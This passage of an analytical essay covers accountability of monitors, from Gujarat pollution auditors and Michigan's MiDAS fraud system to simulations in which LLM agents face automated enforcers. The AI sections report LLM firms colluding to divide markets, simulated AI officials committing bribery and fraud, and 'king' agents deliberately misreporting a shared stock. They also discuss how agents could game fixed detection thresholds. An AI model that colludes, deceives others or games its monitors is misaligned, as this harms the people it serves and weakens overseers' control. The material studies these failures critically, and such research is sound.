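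F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) describes the players as 1,543 farmers from 50 existing producer cooperatives, so many probably had some experience choosing leaders. Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the result to legitimacy, meaning that people defer to someone whose position they accept. A vote can also change who gets the job, because farmers may pick someone they already respect rather than a random person.

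Grossman and Baldassarri, in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, combined the games with data from outside the laboratory. They found that a central authority from within the community increased cooperation, and that the size of the effect depended on how the authority got its power. However, their 1,541 farmers from 50 communities are almost certainly the same group of people, so the study is not independent confirmation.

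The four questions drawn from Bovens do not cover who appointed the monitor, because she has nothing to account for until she has acted. The Ugandan result suggests that who appoints her still matters. An election also holds a monitor accountable if she has to win re-election, as Valencia's syndics do.

### A punisher who takes bribes

An election may make people more willing to accept a punisher's authority, but she can still take bribes. Suppose the free rider in the four-player example offers one of the contributors 10 tokens not to punish him. He ends the round with 34 tokens instead of the 32 he would have earned by contributing, and she also ends with 34. The other two have 24 each. Any bribe between 8 and 12 tokens leaves the free rider and the bribed contributor better off than if he had contributed, while the other two lose 8 tokens each.

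*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes corruption as a contest between cooperation on different scales. A punisher who takes a bribe is cooperating with the briber at the expense of the group, so people who are good at cooperating in families or small circles may be good at corruption too.

Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, added bribery to a public goods game with a central punisher. The possibility of bribes reduced contributions by 25 per cent. Players who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more likely to accept bribes.

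Contributions fell further when leaders had more power to punish, although such power usually raises contributions in games without bribery. One possible reason is that a stronger punisher has more to gain from taking bribes instead of punishing. In the example, once the free rider has kept his tokens, a punisher who can take 15 from him can demand a bribe of up to 15, and one who can take 30 can demand up to 30.

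Measures against corruption, including greater transparency, helped in some versions of the game but reduced contributions further when leaders had little power to punish and the pot paid poor returns. Muthukrishna and colleagues conclude that transparency can do harm in some settings. Perhaps players who see the leader taking bribes and can do nothing about it decide that contributing is pointless. In Bovens's terms, they have information about the leader's conduct but no forum that can act on it.

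### Auditors who depended on the polluters

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the ordinary fee for a pollution audit had much the same effect as a bribe. The state's High Court set up the audit system in 1996, after government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Each year, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who visited in three different seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

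An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But a plant could choose its auditor, agree a price and hire somebody else the following year, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in their study. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

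The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry groups tried and failed to have the audits abolished in court, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

Gujarat's auditors, unlike the false reporters in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, had an incentive to clear plants that were breaking the rules. They reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73 per cent were just below it, between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Independent technicians who measured the same pollutant found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

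### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, assigning 233 at random to the reform and leaving 240 under the old rules. The trial ran through the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the reform changed four things.

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them.
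2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

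The reform stopped plants from choosing and paying their monitors. It did not make the monitors answerable to the people who suffer from the pollution, which a direct equivalent of Valencia's system would have done.

| | Valencia's canal guards | Gujarat's auditors, old system | Gujarat's auditors, reformed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the monitor | A syndic elected by the farmers | The plant | Researchers, at random |
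| Who pays | The farmers | The plant | A central fund |
| Who can end the monitor's work | The syndic | The plant, by hiring someone else, or the regulator | The regulator |
| Who checks the monitor | Farmers waiting for water | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges |

Auditors knew about the back-checks from the start, and in the second year they knew how inaccuracy would lower their pay. The agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations never learned that false reports had consequences. The auditors' pay formula may have had a loophole, though, because it averaged the gaps between the two sets of readings. An auditor who reported too little of one pollutant could offset this by reporting too much of another.

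### More honest reports and less pollution

The back-checks suggest that about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system still put 39 per cent of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

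Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit if the plant was part of the reform. Better firms joining the scheme therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. Nor can the extra resources from higher fees, since a firm could have spent those on all its audits.

Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. If every water pollutant fell by that same 0.30, a common measure of organic pollution would be about 60 milligrams per litre lower at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere. These plants averaged about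 190 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. This fits how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Honest reports apparently led plants to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

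A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

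The researchers also tried more frequent monitoring. They hired recently retired staff of the regulator to inspect a random half of plants, which raised inspections from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues for the trial's funder, gives preliminary results. The inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

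The evidence that making monitors independent works better than adding more of them is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect of the audit reform was a fall of 0.21 standard deviations, compared with about 0.1 for the extra inspections, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant in the reform group got all the reforms together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the reforms separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. With back-checks but no random assignment, lenient auditors would still attract clients. With higher fees but no back-checks, an auditor could pocket the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. With random assignment but the old fees, auditors could not afford to take proper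 readings.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had its own effect. The pollution they reported at plants in the reform group had been declining through the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when the new pay began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change for those plants at the start of the year could also explain the jump. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Near the end of the trial, the researchers back-checked some plants in the comparison group, and auditors with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately.

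A regulator that could afford only one of the four changes would therefore have little to guide its choice.

### Who checked the back-checkers

The colleges were well placed to be honest because they had no business to win from the plants in the trial. They were certified to audit a more polluting class of plants and could not audit these. But the design had no one repeat the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits might shrink over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. In the second year, an auditor in the top pay group earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than one in the bottom group, and could have offered a back-checker a share of the difference.

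The same colleges also took most of the samples in the final pollution survey. If their readings favoured plants in the reform group, both the auditors and the plants could have looked better than they were. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, and the colleges reported many violations.

The auditors' own reports also provide evidence of more honest auditing, independent of what the colleges found. Reports from plants in the reform group were 15 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit than reports from the other plants. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally dirty at the outset, so the worse readings suggest that the auditors were more honest.

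The evidence that pollution fell has less independent support. Reported pollution in the reform group drifted down during each year of the trial, which could mean either that plants were cleaning up or that auditors were gradually becoming lenient again.

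## AI agents given authority over other agents

Valencia's farmers can vote out a syndic who shares the water unfairly, and Gujarat's regulator can strike off a dishonest auditor. Researchers have begun to simulate groups of LLM agents under authorities that the agents cannot remove. Some of these authorities are programs that apply fixed rules, and others are language models.

### A market with published rules

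Competing firms can often earn more by holding back output or dividing up customers. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built an automatic enforcer to stop LLM agents from doing this. Their market has two firms, each run by an LLM agent, and two products. In every round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its supply rises. The design comes from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. The agents in that experiment could not talk to each other, but they soon divided the market, each taking over the product its firm made more cheaply.

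Under Lin and colleagues' demand assumptions, with costs of $40 and $50 a unit, two firms that compete independently each earn about $1,444 a round. If they collude, with each making only its cheaper product and restricting supply, each earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more, and buyers pay $70 a unit instead of about $63.

The enforcer consists of two programs and a file of rules. One program, the Oracle, compares the firms' outputs and market shares with fixed thresholds. It checks for firms that change their output in the same direction at once, outputs that stay unusually similar, and any firm that dominates a product or specialises in one. It does not use a language model, so each check costs very little. When the figures cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case, and the rules determine the next step. The other program, the Controller, confirms that the rules allow that step and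 carries it out.

| Status of the firm | Consequence | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | |
| Under review | Public warning | Expires after a set time |
| Penalised | Fine of 35, 75 or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Sustained improvement, or use of a credit |
| Rehabilitated | None | Soon returns to clear |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

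A firm earns a credit for two rounds of improvement and can use it to lower its fine by one level. Each firm sees its own status and its rival's in the prompt for each round.

Collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by the size of the penalty, is at least as large as the gain. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which would deter a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57 per cent of rounds. With a 100 per cent fine, 20 per cent of rounds would be enough.

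The rules are public, and nobody can change them during a run. The Controller can take only the steps they list, and it logs each one, along with the case behind it. Later entries cannot overwrite earlier ones. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), describes dashboards that would let overseers look up each agent's current status, violations and past sanctions.

### Telling firms not to collude

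Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this enforcer with no governance and with a written prohibition. The prohibition barred firms from coordinating, dividing the market or restricting output. It included a warning that someone might be monitoring them, but carried no penalty. The researchers ran each version 90 times across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the level expected from independent competition.

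| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |

The prohibition barely changed the average collusion grade. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the prohibition, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, with its grade rising from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six pairings.

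This result required frequent enforcement. The enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. In the long experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, the threat of punishment was mostly enough, whereas these firms paid an average of nearly five fines per run.

The improvement may also be narrower than it looks, because the researchers graded firms on two of the things that the enforcer penalised. In its notices, the enforcer told firms to diversify and avoid specialising, and a firm that did so improved its grade whether or not buyers gained anything. Suppose both firms make 30 units of each product. Total supply is the same as when they divide the market, so buyers still pay $70, and each firm earns $1,500, which is more than it would by competing. But neither firm specialises or dominates a product, so the run would get a grade of 0,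 which would hide the problem. The Oracle's check for unusually similar outputs might still catch the two firms.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Firms under enforcement received regular feedback on their own conduct, while firms under the prohibition read the same text every round. A version with notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered. Before the main runs, the researchers tried several combinations of fines and credits and settled on one that reduced severe collusion. Fixing the combination in advance guards against a lucky result, but they describe no similar search for a better-worded prohibition.

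### Who can correct fixed rules

An enforcer of this kind treats the same evidence the same way every time. Firms cannot bribe or persuade it, because it looks only at their outputs and market shares. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, by contrast, the verifier read the accuser's argument. The rules also restrain the enforcer. They blocked 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

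Enforcement is less predictable for the firms than the published rules suggest. The sample notices list the kinds of conduct the enforcer monitors and the current fine rate, but not the thresholds. Publishing the thresholds would make the enforcer easier to predict but also easier to exploit, since a firm could stay just below them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. A mistake in the rules would also affect every case they cover, which matters far more when an automated enforcer fines real people.

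In this experiment, the researchers wrote the rules, chose the penalties and judged the results. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, argue for separating such roles. In their proposal, the team that trains agents to perform well would not control the detection thresholds or the triggers for sanctions. Outsiders would review the system periodically, and operators would rotate the overseeing agents so that the agents being monitored could not learn their blind spots. Humans would keep the power to suspend agents or freeze the whole market. Idowu and colleagues concede that people cannot review millions of interactions a day, so most decisions would still be automatic.

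A firm can recover its good standing by changing its output, but it cannot argue that a case against it was wrong. On the four tests of accountability, the log provides reasons, but firms cannot appeal, nobody can overrule a decision during a run, and the operator can replace the rules only for a later run. The researchers leave the procedure for revising the rules to future work.

The lack of an appeal matters because collusion is hard to attribute. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, so a detector can confuse this with collusion. It is also not always clear which firm is responsible. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm faced a fine of 100 per cent of its profits in round 25 while its rival faced none, although it takes two firms to divide a market. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as the rival having already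 changed its behaviour, but the penalised firm could not ask for an explanation.

### AI agents in government

The Controller has almost no discretion, whereas the agents in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) have a great deal. Each agent plays a public institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, with its own goals and powers. The agents describe their actions in words, and a software moderator passes on messages and determines what happens. The simulation has three forms of government, but their names are only labels for the scenarios, and the researchers warn against reading the results as claims about real countries.

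| | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Executive | Concentrated in party leaders | Elected prime minister, president and cabinet | President, 15 departments and independent regulators |
| Oversight | National assembly and courts | Parliament, constitutional court and electoral commission | Congress, audit office and courts |
| Economy | Centrally planned | Mixed, with a planning commission | Mixed market |

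Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked each segment of the transcripts for corruption, scoring abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. If a single segment scored high enough, the whole run counted as a governance failure. A narrower measure, severe core corruption, covered only the most serious cases of offences such as bribery, theft and fraud.

The table gives the percentage of runs with a governance failure, followed by the percentage with severe core corruption.

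| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 / 50 | 30 / 10 | 75 / 16.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 80 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100 / 60 | 70 / 30 | 90 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100 / 70 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 / 80 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

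### Whether structure matters more than the model

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government affects corruption more than the choice of model does, at least for models that do not fail nearly every time. Each figure for GPT-5-mini comes from 8 to 12 runs, and each figure for the other models comes from 10. GPT-5-mini's 30 per cent failure rate under the socialist structure represents three failures in ten runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

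Even so, the low failure rates under the socialist structure are probably not due to chance. GPT-5-mini and Claude together failed in 4 of 20 runs there and in 28 of 40 under the other two structures. It is much less clear which of those two is worse. GPT-5-mini failed most often under the communist structure and Claude under the federal one, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

The broader claim is weaker because it leaves out the models that failed almost everywhere. Structure made little difference for those models, so excluding them makes structure look more important. With all six models included, the average failure rate ranges from 68 to 89 per cent by structure and from 43 to 100 per cent by model.

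Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that the exceptions occur because a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm the effect of structure. But severe corruption did not rise steadily with size among the Qwen models. The 4-billion-parameter model had it in every run, and the 9-billion-parameter model had it in 80 per cent of communist runs and half of socialist ones. GPT-5-mini and Claude are almost certainly more capable than any of the Qwen models, and they failed less often.

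It is also unclear what made the socialist structure safer. Vedanta and Kumaraguru credit distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal structure had separate branches of government, an audit office and two levels of courts, and both GPT-5-mini and Claude failed there in at least three quarters of runs. The structures also differ in the number of agents, their roles, the economy and the opening description. Changing one feature at a time, for instance by removing only the audit office, would be more informative. The researchers repeated some GPT-5-mini runs without the political labels and report the same broad pattern, but they give no figures.

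The scoring method may also exaggerate the failure rate, because a single bad segment was enough to fail a run, and runs averaged about 156 segments (28,112 segments in 180 runs). If the judge wrongly failed one segment in 400, about a third of perfectly honest runs would count as failures. A structure that produced longer transcripts would also have more chances to fail.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru checked the judge against people on 200 segments. People agreed with 82 per cent of the segments it flagged, and it found 74 per cent of those that people considered corrupt. They infer that their published rates are, if anything, slightly too low. That follows for segments but not necessarily for whole runs, because one false alarm can make an honest run count as a failure, while a missed segment often doesn't change the result if the judge flags another in the same run. The published rates use stricter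 thresholds than this check did, which should remove some of the false alarms.

Some failures may not involve misconduct by the agents. One example of bribery reads "Black market fuel syndicates bribe transport officers and divert shipments". This sounds like an official reporting other people's crimes, so an agent that exposed corruption might cause its own run to fail. If so, the federal structure may have scored badly partly because it had more institutions looking for wrongdoing. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by having the judge record who did what.

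The study provides little evidence on how to restrain such officials. Vedanta and Kumaraguru write that light safeguards, including a charter against bribes and collusion, help in some settings but do not reliably prevent severe failures. However, their appendix says the comparison between runs with and without the charter has not yet been done. Some agents acted as courts and auditors, but the study does not report whether they ever stopped anyone. The judge only read the transcripts afterwards and could not intervene.

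### One agent with more power than the others

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a laboratory experiment that Ostrom ran with James Cox and James Walker, and varies an agent's power one step at a time. The dominant agent in the simulation harvests a shared resource but does not monitor or punish anyone, so the results concern unchecked power in general rather than enforcement.

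Four copies of one model share a stock worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 is left, the stock collapses and the game ends. Starting from a full stock, the group can take $60 a round indefinitely. An agent's payoff for the round is

payoff = (amount it takes) / 3 + (amount left by everyone) / 4

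so an agent gains slightly in the current round by taking more, while the group loses.

In the basic version, all four agents choose at the same time. Borah then made one of them a "boss", which sees what the others have taken before it chooses but has the same $30 limit. A "king" also moves last and can take everything left. In the final version, the king first tells the others the size of the stock and can misreport it. Survival means the stock lasts all 12 rounds.

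| | Runs that survived, of 30 | Average fall in survival rate | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 27 | | 11.5 |
| Boss moves last | 14 | 53% | 8.2 |
| King has no limit | 7 | 77% | 4.5 |
| King can also misreport the stock | 4 | 87% | 3.8 |

These figures cover the six main models, with five runs each. Each percentage is the average of the individual models' falls relative to the equal version. For the five other models Borah tested, moving last did little harm, and the stock survived in 22 of 25 runs with a boss. Across all eleven models, the falls are 35, 73 and 87 per cent.

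The statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. Borah set the models to always choose their most likely wording, so repeated runs of the same model were often nearly identical. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, destroyed the stock in the second round of all five runs with an unlimited king.

The king usually harmed itself as well. Suppose the other three take $12 each and leave $84. If the king takes it all, it receives a payoff of 28 and the game ends. If it takes $24, it receives 23 and the stock recovers to $120. If it does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth, it receives a total of 281, about ten times what it would get by taking everything in the first round. GPT-4o's kings followed roughly this strategy, taking about $15 a round and then about $75 in the last. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $73 in the first round.

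When Borah asked the models separately to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds, they all chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time, so an inability to work out the better strategy does not fully explain their behaviour. The names do not seem to explain it either, because replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no meaningful difference for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, the two models Borah checked.

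Kings that could misreport the stock did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by announcing less than the true amount. They had been told in the prompt that they could do this, and the other agents had been warned that the announcement might be false. The stock was already likely to collapse under an honest king, and it lasted 0.7 fewer rounds on average when the king could misreport, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The clearer effect was that the king's average share of what the others had left rose from 56 to 65 per cent.

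The $30 limit made a larger difference. The stock lasted longer under a boss, who had the limit, than under a king, who did not, in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs, and the king's stock lasted longer in only one. GPT-5's boss took the full $30 in every round, but its workers took only about $9 each, and the stock survived every time. GPT-5's kings destroyed the stock within about four rounds. Such a limit works even if the agent is greedy, although it does not make the shares fair.

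Borah compares the limit to the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's account of lasting commons. The limit is closer to the Controller's fixed list of permitted steps, because it rules out an action in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. Nobody has to catch a boss taking $40, because the software blocks it. But the limit came from outside the group, and the other agents could not set one, talk to each other, or punish or replace the king. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a king that had to win re-election, as Valencia's syndics do, would have taken less.

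## An automated fraud monitor with the power to fine

Michigan once gave a computer system the kind of authority over people that simulated AI officials have only over other programs. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. MiDAS decided who was guilty, fined them and started collecting the money. It was a conventional program that followed fixed rules. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency wrote the rules, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, programmed them.

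### From a mismatch to a fine

An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when a claimant's benefits did not match the wage records. Those records listed earnings by quarter, so MiDAS spread each quarter's earnings evenly over 13 weeks. A dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023, FindLaw), a later appeal in the same case, gives the example of a woman who claims benefits in January and earns $1,300 from a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 every week that quarter, so her honest January claim would look false. The system also had trouble importing data. According to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, it often accused people without all the information it needed.

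MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire that neither mentioned fraud nor explained what had raised the suspicion. It asked whether she had intentionally provided false information, but answering "No" made no difference. The outcome depended on a second question, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?"

| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| I needed the money | Fraud |
| Someone else reported for me, or filed my claim | Fraud |
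| I had not been paid yet, gave my net pay, misunderstood the form, or thought my employer had reported my earnings | Overpaid by mistake; repay the benefits |
| Other | Case leaves the automatic process |
| No reply in time | Fraud |

Claimants had ten days to reply, or 14 if they dealt with the agency by post, according to the district court. Many did not know they had to reply. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it wrote to people who had long since found work. Its messages often went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer used. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings were made because the claimant had not replied.

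Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of assessing it. It treated silence, or the wrong box on a form, as proof.

Three letters followed. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, another said she had intentionally misled it, and the third demanded the money. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and unpaid debts grew by 1 per cent a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, after whom the case is named, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The agency had posted its notices to her online account, but she was no longer seeking benefits and had not read them. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand and then intercepted her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

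### What the staff did

Staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, but they followed the same rules as the program. An employee who handled an unanswered questionnaire would therefore also record it as fraud.

It was not always clear whether an employee had decided anything. In Kristen Mendyk's case, a staff member opened the file, but the fraud findings were logged under "batch", the label for automatic processing. The changes took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency official who reviewed the file nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

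The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to have an examiner review each of the program's recommendations. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the program, but not to agree. That would have made agreeing easier, but a person would at least have reviewed each case after the questionnaire and before the fine. CSG also wanted to end what it saw as a reluctance among staff to find people guilty of fraud.

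### How many findings were wrong

The agency eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the business association SBAM reported the total number of reversals.

| How the agency first handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
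| Decided by the computer | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,000) |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 10,000) |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% (43,928) |

The cases involved 49,910 people, some of whom were accused in more than one. The agency did not say how many were wrongly accused. An earlier, widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent came from a first review of about 22,000 cases.

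Investigators seem to have helped reduce mistakes, but their cases may also have been less prone to mistakes than the others. For instance, a claimant who ticked "Other" and explained herself gave an investigator more information to use. Even so, more than four in ten of the findings that reached an investigator were wrong.

After a reversal, claimants might still have to repay benefits, but they would not have to pay a penalty several times as large. The agency says most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

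The agency promised refunds of $20.8 million, less than $500 per reversed case. Its bills were often far larger, so it had probably collected only a small part of what it demanded. Some of the harm had little to do with refunds. The state had brought criminal charges against 186 people before dropping them (Associated Press, 2017), and three of the four remaining plaintiffs in Cahoo's case had declared bankruptcy.

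### The court cases

A federal lawsuit against agency staff, *Zynda v. Arwood*, produced the first settlement. The agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the fraud findings. It said the agreement codified practices it had adopted since switching off automatic decisions in August 2015 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

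Cahoo and others sued the agency's officials and contractors for damages in 2017. Two years later, a federal appeals court let their claim proceed, because any reasonable official would have known not to take people's property as the plaintiffs alleged. But the district court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the evidence showed that the agency had sent the remaining plaintiffs notices months or years before it took any money. In 2023 the appeals court ruled for the last two officials in the case. Officials are immune from such claims unless they violate clearly established law, and no earlier case had found notices and appeal rights like these inadequate.

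The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The majority agreed that it made no sense to let a program make findings about a person's intent, and one judge dissented because she thought a jury should hear the case. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes their property. The justices did not decide whether the agency had violated that right. Three months later, the state announced a $20 million settlement.

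It took nearly nine years from the launch of MiDAS to establish that its victims could claim damages from the state at all.

### Where the penalties went

Under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 421.10*, the state puts penalties and interest into a special fund, and the agency must authorise any spending from it. Gielczyk (2019) found in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a report for the state's House Fiscal Agency, that yearly revenue rose from $26.7 million in the financial year before MiDAS to $61 million in 2015–16. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from people who had done nothing wrong. Revenue was already rising before MiDAS, and some of it came from employers who paid their contributions late.

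The dissenting judge in Cahoo's appeal wrote that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million during its brief use of MiDAS. Gielczyk's figures show a smaller increase. The penalty account's balance rose from $35 million just before the launch to $110 million two years later, and did not reach $160 million until 2018.

This arrangement gave the agency a financial reason not to look for errors, because each one it found would reduce the fund. Gujarat's auditors similarly stood to lose business by reporting honestly. But there is little evidence that the penalty money influenced anyone's decisions. The agency received about $77 million in penalties and interest in its two financial years with MiDAS and spent only about $2 million of it, because federal funds covered most of its costs. Other parts of the government later had a use for the money too. From 2015, lawmakers let the state also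 spend it on job training, and they later moved $10 million into the state's general budget.

A simpler explanation may be that the agency lost almost nothing when it made an error. Checking a finding took staff time, while the harm from a wrong finding fell on the accused person. The agency would have had the same reason to avoid checking even if no one had received the penalty money.

### Four tests of accountability

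On paper, MiDAS did fairly well on the four tests drawn from Bovens. Claimants received written reasons and could appeal through several levels, judges and agency staff could reverse a finding, and the director could switch the system off.

The agency told people why it thought they were ineligible, but not why it thought they had lied. It could hardly have explained the second, because in most cases its only evidence of intent was an unanswered form.

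The right to appeal was of little use to people who learned of the finding after the 30 days had passed. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. They gave a phone number for questions, but the state auditor found that over 90 per cent of calls went unanswered. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, though people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

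Even an appeal made on time did not always stop collection. Grant Bauserman protested online when the agency billed him for $19,910. His protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, the agency seized his tax refund anyway. Three months later, it read the information he had submitted, cancelled the finding and returned his money.

The people who could overrule a finding rarely saw one. Collection staff dealt with claimants every day but could not stop collection, and they told claimants who phoned to dispute a finding to hang up and call customer service. Staff who prepared files for opposing claimants' bankruptcies had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid. Staff could pass a case along without anyone examining it, which was Bovens's problem of many hands inside the agency. According to the dissent, the agency also sent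 judges its reasons privately and took some judges who objected off fraud appeals. At that stage of the case, the court had to accept the plaintiffs' version of any disputed facts.

The agency took 22 months to switch the system off. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw, 2021), Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the automatic fraud rules but nobody acted on his advice. It is unclear whether he advised the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, or her predecessor. Moffett-Massey stopped the automatic decisions after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the agency had broken federal law. Moffett-Massey kept her post until January 2017, when the state moved her to special projects (Associated Press, 2017).

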